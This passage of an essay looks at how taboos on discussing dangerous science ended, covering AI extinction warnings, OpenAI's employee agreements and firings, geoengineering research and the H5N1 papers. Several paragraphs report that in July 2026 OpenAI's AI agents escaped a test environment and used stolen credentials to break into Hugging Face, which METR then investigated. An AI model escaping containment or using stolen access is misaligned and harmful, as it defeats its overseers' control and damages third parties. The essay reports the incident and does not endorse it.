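Attitudes changed fast that spring. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) described a White House press conference at which a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed. The newsletter *AI #14* reported that "no one laughed" when the subject came up there again around the end of May.

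OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Bengio, asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. In early May, Hinton announced that he had left Google. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories.

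### What changed their minds

Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He began to doubt this in 2022, and he credits PaLM, a language model Google announced that April, seven months before ChatGPT came out. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he recalls that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" until PaLM explained why a joke was funny. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

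Hinton explained his reasoning at a conference that May, as Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But the new models held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any person, with far fewer connections than a brain. Many copies of one model could also run on different machines, and whatever one copy learned, the others could have at once.

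Bengio adds to this argument that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. A model made of 100 billion 16-bit numbers contains 1.6 trillion bits. Sending them at the speed of speech would take about 1,300 years, while a link between computers that carries 100 billion bits per second would take 16 seconds. This difference is a good reason to think that machines able to learn as well as people would soon overtake them, but not that they would do harm. Hinton's argument for harm relied on instrumental convergence, as he expected systems that choose their own subgoals to seek control.

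Bengio's reversal was slower. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then proved noticeably better at reasoning, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had argued in his own papers that such systems lacked something they needed for deliberate reasoning, and had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. If larger models were already closing that gap and his method might close the rest, human-level AI could be near. He cut his estimate of the time remaining from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

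Bengio only then read widely about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That was also true in 2019, when he read Stuart Russell's book on the subject and carried on as before. Both men had known of the danger for years, but in 2022 and 2023 they learned that it might arrive in their own or their grandchildren's lifetimes. In April 2023, Bengio said that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, and cited an "unexpected acceleration" (remark collected in Matuschak, 2023, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*).

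The timing supports these accounts, even though they come from the two men themselves and people like to think that evidence changed their minds. Neither had won a new prize or suddenly become freer to speak in 2022. As recently as 2014 or 2015, Bengio had used his reputation to play down the same worry, which helped keep the subject marginal until the technology changed his mind.

### Why colleagues listened

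Deep learning researchers had dismissed Russell and Bostrom as outsiders, but they could not dismiss Hinton or Bengio that way because they used Hinton's and Bengio's methods every day. Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

They were also speaking against their own life's work. Hinton told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted it. In Time's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio described how hard it was to learn that work he had thought good for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". As with Crutzen, it was hard to accuse either of promoting a pet project. Hinton risked less than some reports suggested, since he was 75 and said he was leaving Google partly because of his age. But he had kept quiet about the companies while he worked for one. He had signed neither of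 that spring's earlier open letters, and he said afterwards that he left so he could discuss the dangers without considering how this affected Google.

Hinton and Bengio's standing did not bring leading researchers into agreement. Yann LeCun, a fellow Turing Award winner who was then leading AI research at Meta, did not sign the extinction statement. Researchers who wanted to ignore the risk could still cite him, but they could no longer use the excuse that only outsiders believed in it, because Hinton and Bengio did too.

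### The one-sentence statement

The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, the former student in Bengio's laboratory, had proposed limiting the statement to one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that a long list of policies would have divided people who shared the basic concern.

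The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads like a remedy for pluralistic ignorance. It acknowledges that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and says the statement is meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts share these concerns. Common knowledge means that each person knows the others are worried and knows that the others know it. A private survey cannot provide this, because respondents never see one another's names.

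More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organizers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major laboratories, where some employees added their names. This sequence roughly fits a cascade, if a famous first speaker influences others as much as several ordinary speakers would.

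Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private, and that even people in AI wrongly thought there were "only a handful of doomers". He was promoting the statement, and his description does not fit its best-known signatories very well. Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that AI could "go quite wrong". If many people did come out, they were probably less famous researchers, and nobody counted how many of them had held the view for years.

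The pause letter, published only two months before the statement, drew far fewer names from the leading laboratories. It called for those laboratories to stop work, while the statement made no specific demands and so was much easier for their employees to sign. Some employees may also have become braver in the meantime.

Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that extinction had been a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers had feared for their careers. He called 2023 a "watershed moment".

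### Distraction and marketing

Many researchers who had spent years studying the harms of existing AI systems were exasperated. Two weeks before the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Hinton by warning against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about the harm companies were already doing, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

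Others doubted the signatories' motives. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is very powerful. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to a man in a quarrel who shouts "hold me back!", though he conceded that most of the signatories meant well.

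Marketing could explain why a chief executive signed, but it is a poor explanation for Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google. Brauner and Chan, who had helped collect the signatures, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Academics can also gain attention and grants from alarming claims, but this applies equally to those who study present harms.

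Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more substantial case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They expected people to do terrible things with AI well before any AI went rogue, and feared that rules written for future rogue systems would entrench the companies whose leaders had signed. They also questioned what the signatories really believed. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the executives should shut down their data centres at once, but if the danger depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, present harms were more urgent.

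Bengio's account suggests an answer to that dilemma. He thought more computing power and data might take existing methods most of the way to dangerous AI, so the danger could be some years off and still not depend on a discovery no one could foresee. The challenge to the executives is harder to answer. Those who ranked the risk with nuclear war went on building larger models, and usually said a rival would do so if they stopped.

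Brauner and Chan argued that no one had to choose between the two kinds of risk, because both arise partly from systems that do not do what their designers intended. They gave the example of an American health system that used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending to measure need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. A far more capable system that optimized for the wrong measure could do much more damage. The two kinds of risk do share this cause, but their remedies compete for money and legislators' time, a point Brauner and Chan only partly concede.

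The journal *Nature* came closest to asking people to stop talking, in a June 2023 editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages investment and an international race, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. It called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk "not constructive". Like the moral hazard argument about geoengineering, this objection concerns the effects of discussion and leaves open whether the danger is real.

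Price and Connelly (2023) made that complaint in *Nature and the Machines*. They argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. That figure is useless as a target, because nobody can measure a probability that small for a technology that does not exist yet. But *Nature* had dismissed a warning from some of the field's leading scientists without showing that the risk was anywhere near that low.

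The critics of 2023 argued openly, under their own names and mostly on the merits, and the people they criticized kept talking, as in any ordinary disagreement. By then, employers were putting more effective pressure on people not to speak.

### Contracts and dismissals

A few companies hold much of the evidence about how advanced AI behaves, and their staff can lose a job or a fortune by discussing it. This report calls that secrecy, although it can also lead staff to censor themselves well beyond what their contracts require.

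In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticize the company or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. She found that those who refused could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars (reproduced in Willison 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he gave up equity worth 85 percent of his family's net worth.

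Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, in which he said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company then released former employees from the agreements. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, a clause like this gets people to sign, and those who signed could not tell anyone why they were quiet.

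On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, as SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported. Six of the 13 withheld their names because they still thought it unsafe to be identified, although their chief executives had signed a public warning about extinction a year earlier.

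The dispute of October 2026 began with an accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three published a letter disputing this, which the Associated Press covered in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was how he had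 communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI responded that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether sharing it broke a reasonable rule. A company that lets outside evaluators see its systems does need rules about what those evaluators receive.

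The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three had an interest in saying so, and they were no longer at the company to see it firsthand. But if someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can be fired for how he did it, and nobody explains what was forbidden, cautious colleagues will avoid saying even things that may be allowed.

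### What people say in December 2026

Heads of AI companies and heads of government now publicly discuss the possible loss of human control over AI. Legislators invite researchers to testify about extinction, and Krueger told Canadian legislators that the issue should be every nation's top foreign policy priority. CyberScoop reported that Bengio and Hinton have since signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence. Many researchers still think such fears are exaggerated, but they now have to argue with some of the most respected people in their field.

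Events are also still changing minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, describes someone who found the arguments for catastrophe intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about them. The Hugging Face break-in made the danger feel real to them for the first time. This is only one post, but Bengio's account of reading Russell's book is very similar.

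AI researchers can now say that AI might kill everyone without much risk of ridicule. Staff at leading laboratories hesitate most over particulars, such as what an unreleased model did in a test or whether their employer is keeping a safety promise. Some of this silence is justified, since details of a new way to attack computers could help criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI gave that kind of reason in December 2026 for withholding their methods of attacking cryptography. But an employee who wants to report a failed safeguard may face the same confidentiality rules as one who wants to publish an attack, and may need to consult a lawyer first.

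## Did ending the silence help?

Scientists can now publish on cooling the planet, and AI researchers can talk about extinction, without much risk to their reputations. Judging whether that did any good would require comparing the present with a world in which nobody had spoken. Comparing it with the years before the silence ended is not enough, because somebody else might have spoken a little later. If geoengineering research would have grown anyway, but more slowly, Crutzen deserves credit or blame only for speeding it up.

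A fair assessment also has to count harms, and to separate the effects of open discussion from those of events. Hinton's warning came a few months after ChatGPT, and funding for geoengineering surged during some of the hottest years on record. The benefits are hard to measure too, because many of them are a kind of insurance. No government has tried to cool the planet and H5N1 has not caused a pandemic, so there has been little chance to see how useful the knowledge is.

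### What geoengineering research has found

The climate modeller Ben Kravitz told SRM360 that when he entered the field in 2007, he read every paper ever published on geoengineering in a couple of days. Nobody could do that now. Möller found that the geoengineering literature grew over six times as fast as the climate literature, though that figure includes work on removing carbon dioxide. Official assessments followed from Britain's Royal Society in 2009, the US National Academies in 2021, the UN Environment Programme in 2023 and the European Commission's scientific advisers in 2024. The Royal Society reviewed the science again in 2025, in *Solar radiation modification*.

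Funding came later than the papers. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) traced $267 million through 2025, of which $214 million came in the last five years, compared with $19.1 million from 2011 to 2015. Britain has committed more than any other government. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £57 million programme that includes small outdoor experiments, and another funder is spending £10.5 million on four computer-modelling projects, according to UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research*. A separate count by the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, found that spending rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025. The foundation thinks the real amounts are at least three or four times higher. Even so, they are very small compared with the $2 trillion invested worldwide in clean energy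 in 2025.

About four-fifths of the money SRM360 traced arrived at least 15 years after Crutzen's essay, so the essay can hardly have been the main cause. The failure of climate policy explains the timing better. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss intervening in the climate, as Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported. Joshua Elliott, who directs the programme that organized the meeting, said existing plans had no chance of leading to a safe climate, and called Donald Trump's second election "such a nail in the coffin".

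The research has confirmed Crutzen's main claim. The Royal Society found robust evidence that a globally coordinated programme could lower the average temperature and reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. But cooling the Earth by 1 °C would take roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Mount Pinatubo released in 1991, though recent estimates of the amount differ by more than a factor of two. By that measure, Crutzen's estimate was probably several times too low.

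Modelling has also made vague worries about side effects more definite. Average rainfall would fall more than if the same cooling came from reducing greenhouse gases. The particles would speed up the reactions that destroy ozone and alter the winds that distribute it. The amount of ozone lost would depend partly on the amount of ozone-depleting gas in the air, which is falling under international agreements. Injecting particles only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could shift tropical rains. Spreading the injections over several latitudes on both sides of the equator works better in the models, but the models still cannot reliably predict how rainfall would change in a particular country.

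The Royal Society says the danger of stopping the injections depends on how long the stop lasts. An interruption of a few months to a year would probably do little harm. After a permanent stop, at least half of the warming the particles had offset would return within a decade. If they had been offsetting 0.4 °C or more, the Earth would warm faster than it has in recent decades. Even a temporary programme, meant only to keep warming to 1.5 °C while emissions fell, could last more than a century.

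Perhaps the most useful finding for a government is that it would be hard to tell whether the programme was working. In four simulations of Beijing that were identical except for natural variation, the temperature trend in the decade after injections began ranged from renewed warming to cooling. It could take decades to detect an effect on surface temperature with confidence. A country that suffered a drought in the meantime could blame the programme, and nobody could quickly prove it wrong.

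A government would want to know these things before it started, and most of them would be unknown if climate scientists had avoided the subject. But in their 2017 retrospective, Lawrence and Crutzen reviewed a decade of model results and the difficulties of governing the technology, and concluded that "the overall verdict is still out", as Lawrence later quoted. In 2026 Lawrence still hoped that people would "someday" be able to judge whether Crutzen had been wise. Both men had a personal stake in the answer being yes, so their doubt is more credible.

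### Start-ups, conspiracy theories and bans

Openness also brought in people Crutzen had not been addressing. Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million, 28 percent of the funding SRM360 could trace through 2025. It is developing reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). A company that finds a serious side effect may lose its only product, so it has a reason to play the problem down, whereas a university team can publish the finding and apply for another grant.

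Another start-up, Make Sunsets, carried out small releases without seeking public support. A University of Washington team made a similar mistake when it did not tell the public or local leaders well in advance that it planned to spray sea-salt particles in Alameda, California, to test a way of brightening clouds. The city council voted unanimously against the experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* describes both cases and notes that teams had completed only three of the 14 outdoor experiments on SRM360's list for 2008 to 2028.

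Many Americans nevertheless believe that large-scale spraying has already begun. According to the "chemtrail" theory, the trails behind aircraft contain toxic chemicals that the government releases on purpose. The federation blames this theory for much of the support for state bans. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law forbids releasing any substance into the air to affect the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight.

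The University of Houston (2026) counted 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both in 38 states since 2023. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026), which covers only solar geoengineering, counted 37 states in July. Most of the bills failed. The Federation of American Scientists reports that one of the 70 bills introduced in 2026 became law, though it still lists only three states with bans. The Houston study found that the bans had undermined legitimate research and imposed needless costs on businesses. It recommends permits instead, which would allow supervised research but strictly limit deployment.

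The chemtrail theory was already circulating in the 1990s, so scientists did not create it by talking about geoengineering. But the research gave believers something real to point to, and the more scientists discussed stratospheric particles, the easier it became to confuse the research with the theory. Secrecy makes this worse, because people who already suspect a cover-up will not be reassured by an experiment they learn about from a newspaper.

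Politicians are still less open than scientists. Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, cites two former officials who said that American and European policymakers were considering the technology but would not say so in public. One of them, Cynthia Scharf, feared that populist leaders might seize on it in a crisis. Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher, said that if President Trump decided to reflect sunlight, "tomorrow or next week we could be heading to deployment". Even after such a decision, developing the equipment might take a decade or more, according to estimates cited by the Royal Society. That would leave time to agree on rules, although Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that states and companies increasingly want a strategic advantage from geoengineering and that governance is lagging.

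Climate scientists' greatest fear was that discussing geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In July 2026 a former Trump adviser openly made the argument they had dreaded, that research on solar geoengineering might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline (Hiar 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*). So far there is little sign that such talk has had any effect. SRM360 found no fossil-fuel money behind geoengineering research. Carbon dioxide emissions were more than 25 percent higher in 2025 than in 2006, but they had risen faster between 1990 and 2005, when hardly anyone discussed geoengineering. Cheaper solar power and slower growth in China could hide a modest effect, so this comparison rules out only a large one.

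### What became of the H5N1 papers

In 2012, supporters of full publication said that health officials could watch for the mutations described in the H5N1 papers and that governments could choose better vaccines. The outbreak of H5N1 in American dairy cattle tested both claims.

Officials confirmed the virus in cows in March 2024, but genetic evidence suggests that it had passed from birds to cattle in late 2023 and spread for months before anybody looked for it. The list of mutations could help only once somebody took samples, and many farmers were reluctant to have their herds tested. The dissenters on the US biosecurity board had warned in 2012 that surveillance was too weak to use the list, and in this case they were right.

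Once laboratories had samples, they checked them for known mutations. The virus from an infected dairy worker in Texas had a change that helps bird flu multiply in mammals. Fouchier's team had added the same change to its virus because virologists had already known of its effect for about a decade. In December 2024 a team at Scripps Research led by James Paulson and Ian Wilson reported in *Science* that one mutation could let the cattle virus's surface protein attach to human-type receptors. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's viruses had both contained that mutation, so the 2012 papers made it an obvious one to test. But researchers also knew it from the flu viruses that caused the pandemics of 1957 and 1968.

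The Scripps team used the isolated protein rather than live virus, which suggests that virologists could have learned part of what the 2012 papers reported without making a more transmissible virus. But experiments on the protein alone cannot show that a whole virus will spread through the air between animals. The papers' most important contribution was probably this proof that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and the journals could have printed it without the methods.

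The papers seem to have mattered even less for vaccines. Flu scientists who advise the World Health Organization wrote in 2014 that such experiments help them decide which strains to prepare for. But in 2024 American officials turned to vaccine strains that laboratories had already made from related bird viruses. The officials judged these strains mainly by whether the antibodies they produce recognize the circulating virus. That test does not require knowing which mutations let the virus spread between ferrets.

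Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an accident to the two papers. This is only partly reassuring, because the feared event was always unlikely in any given year. Even if publication had added a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance of no disaster in the 14 years since 2012 would be about 99 percent. The lack of a known disaster therefore doesn't establish whether the board's majority was right. The benefits, however, have been smaller than supporters promised.

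### AI safety after the warnings

Research on AI safety was growing before Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that papers on the subject roughly quadrupled in number between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. The warnings of 2023 had a clearer effect on governments. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, that acknowledged a potential for "catastrophic" harm. Britain opened an institute to test advanced models the same month, and the United States soon set up its own.

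Laws followed the end of the silence. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed an act requiring large AI companies to write risk-reduction plans and undergo annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

Scientists' warnings about extinction probably changed the contents of AI laws, though ChatGPT would have led to new laws without them and the European Union had already proposed its AI Act in 2021. According to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement. Kayser-Bril regrets this change, but it is good evidence that the warnings had an effect that the technology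 alone might not have had.

It is harder to show that ending the silence has made AI safer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an independent evaluator, METR, was available to investigate. Having such an evaluator is an improvement, but the agents had still escaped from their test environment.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

The most serious criticism of people who warned about AI is that they helped create what they feared. A warning that machines could become more powerful than humanity is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because ambitious people also learn from it that such machines may be possible and that whoever builds them first will matter a great deal.

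The origins of three leading laboratories support the charge. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in an interview the following year. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by a group worried about the dangers of superhuman AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Altman had written to Musk that year that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, partly over safety. Its first large investor, Jaan Tallinn, had spent years funding work on AI risk.

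In February 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger, with getting many people interested in human-level AI. He also said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman's account largely fits the history. Some people started AI companies because they feared AI, and others feared those companies enough to start rivals.

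It is far less certain how much this sped up the development of powerful AI. Deep learning began to succeed in 2012 because of faster chips, larger datasets and decades of work by people such as Hinton, who was not yet worried. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 for ordinary scientific and commercial reasons. Meta built a large laboratory under LeCun, who rejected the warnings. Before ChatGPT came out, Google already had the language model that alarmed Hinton. OpenAI probably contributed to the race mainly by spending heavily on larger models and then releasing one to the public. Without OpenAI, the race might have started a year or more later, but it would very likely still have happened.

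People at these companies reply that somebody was going to build such systems anyway, so it is better to have cautious people among the leaders. Anthropic argues that it needs access to the most capable models to study how to make them safe. This could be true, but every new competitor can say the same, and each one adds to the pressure on the others to hurry.

The charge also applies mainly to warnings from before 2016, when most AI researchers ignored the subject. All three companies already existed by the time Hinton and Bengio spoke out. Professors' silence may even have made the problem worse, because entrepreneurs and investors, who usually respond to an important technology by starting companies, took the warnings seriously before most professors did.

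Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction now protects the AI industry. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, on this account, draw attention to future disasters so that politicians will neglect present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. None of the executives who signed the March 2023 pause letter paused development. That September, the president of the European Commission praised the companies' voluntary rules right after mentioning extinction, and some months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

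The executives' failure to act on their own words is a fair reason to doubt their motives, but the rest of the argument shows only that one event followed another. Kayser-Bril offers no evidence of a plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed that the story worked. He also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its many signatories. If the talk of extinction was meant to avoid regulation, it has not worked well in Illinois, where the new duties fall on the large companies. It has probably drawn some attention away from present harms, but there is little evidence that it has kept the industry from being regulated.

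### Benefits, harms and the cost of delay

| Case | Benefits | Harms | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Better knowledge of cooling, rainfall, ozone and the danger of stopping | Private ventures with a stake in deployment; state bans; a new argument for fossil fuels | Strong for the knowledge; moderate for the bans; weak for any effect on emissions |
| H5N1 papers | Proof that the virus could spread between mammals; some help in interpreting mutations | A possible aid to misuse; none known | Moderate that the benefits were modest; very weak on the size of the risk |
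| Catastrophic AI risk | Evaluation bodies, safety laws and more research | Early warnings helped to start competing laboratories; less attention to present harms | Strong that the warnings influenced the founders; weak on how much they sped up AI or made it safer |

Delay probably did the most harm in AI. Before about 2012, researchers had no systems that resembled today's, so an earlier debate might have produced little except philosophy. Over the next decade they had working neural networks to study, but safety remained a small specialty while the models improved. When ChatGPT was released, governments had no institutes to test it and companies had few reliable methods for controlling its successors. A larger field might not have solved these problems in that decade, but researchers would have learned sooner which methods fail.

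The silence about geoengineering set research back by at least a decade. No government has yet needed the missing results, but the delay could matter a great deal if one turns to the technology in an emergency before scientists understand its effects on regional rainfall. Delaying the H5N1 papers by a few months did almost no harm, since no pandemic began in that time and both teams used it to improve their manuscripts.

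The delay in investigating the origin of COVID-19 may have done permanent damage, because animals, samples and memories from a first outbreak do not last. A serious international inquiry would have been most useful in early 2020. But China controlled the evidence, so investigators might not have seen any more of it even if virologists had spoken more openly.

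## Attempts to restore restraint after a taboo has broken

A taboo on discussing a subject is hard to restore because the published papers remain available and anyone who argues for renewed silence has to bring the subject up. People who regret the end of a taboo have therefore mostly tried to limit funding, experiments or the use of a technology while discussion continues.

### The proposed non-use agreement

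Clive Hamilton, the opponent of geoengineering who thought Crutzen's critics had lost the argument, tried to reopen it in *Nature* (Hamilton 2013). He attacked the idea that "we should at least do the research", writing that research creates a lobby of scientists and investors who gain if somebody uses the technology. He also asked why governments too weak to cut emissions would manage solar geoengineering any better.

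In January 2022 Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, in *Solar geoengineering*, proposed an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would commit to five things:

- keeping their funding agencies from supporting development of the technology
- banning outdoor experiments on their territory
- refusing patents
- not deploying technology that others develop
- objecting to solar geoengineering as a policy option in international institutions, including in the assessments of the UN's climate science panel

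The agreement could begin with a few like-minded governments. Biermann and colleagues expected that even a partial coalition would discourage funders and companies elsewhere.

Their main argument is that the political decisions would be unfair, including how much to cool the planet, where to put the particles, how long to continue and who pays for any damage. They think these decisions could be fair only if the most vulnerable countries had a collective veto, which powerful countries would never grant. The UN General Assembly cannot enforce its decisions, and the Security Council cannot act against its five permanent members.

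This standard is demanding. Poor countries also have no veto over the emissions that are warming them, so a world that fails to meet the standard may still have to choose between two unfair outcomes. But the standard is a good reason to doubt plans that assume a cooperative world government, as many computer models in effect do.

The proposal would not prohibit climate or atmospheric research, and four of its five commitments concern money, patents or equipment. The fifth comes closest to restoring the earlier taboo on discussion. The stated aim is to stop the "normalization" of the technology and make it unattractive to any serious research group. A taboo has a similar effect on researchers, but under the proposal governments would announce the rule and people could argue against it.

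Edward Parson and four colleagues published the main scholarly reply in 2024. According to American University's *Simon Nicholson, Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (2024), they argued that the ban would deprive future leaders of the knowledge they need to limit climate risks safely or to reject the technology. They proposed regulating research separately from deployment, weighing the risks of geoengineering against those of warming, treating favourable and unfavourable results alike, and bringing more countries into the discussion. They also welcomed normalization as a way to get the technology properly assessed and regulated.

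The two sides disagree most about whether research can stay separate from deployment. Scientists have studied reflecting sunlight for decades without any government deploying it, which suggests that research does not readily lead to deployment. Most of the funding is recent, though, and some of it comes from investors who expect a product.

Supporters and opponents of a ban on solar geoengineering disagree about what caution requires. In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that solar geoengineering was not a viable response to climate change, but said continued research under international oversight was prudent. Supporters of the ban replied in the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* that precaution means restraining a risky activity and does not justify experimenting with it. A legal analysis that November, described in the University of Amsterdam's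 *Precaution means non-use* (2026), argued that small tests cannot show what a global programme would do, and that a test large enough to show it would impose the same risks as the programme itself.

That is a strong argument against expecting outdoor tests to prove the technology safe. It is a weaker argument against research, because even when scientists can't prove a scheme safe, they can find a reason to reject it, as Ralph Cicerone's team did with its ozone plan.

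UNEP's paper also suggested that some advocates of restriction wanted to silence debate. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign, which has more than 600 academic supporters, replied that they "have enlivened" the debate. The campaign's proposal did produce years of published argument.

### The balloon that never flew

The most prominent target of attempts to restore restraint was Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, which Frank Keutsch and David Keith had started. They planned to send a 600-kilogram payload up about 20 kilometres, release a small amount of particles and measure how the plume behaved.

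The Keutsch Group first wanted to test its winch, propellers and navigation on a balloon flight over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. The flight would have carried no particles, nor any device for releasing them. The group pointed to estimates of more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights worldwide in 2019. It chose Sweden partly because no American operator could offer a suitable launch that summer.

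Harvard had appointed an independent advisory committee, and the team promised not to fly its balloon without the committee's approval. But nobody had consulted the Saami, the Indigenous people of the region. The Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups objected to this in *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* and warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, then called off the flight in agreement with Harvard. The advisory committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden until the public there had been heard.

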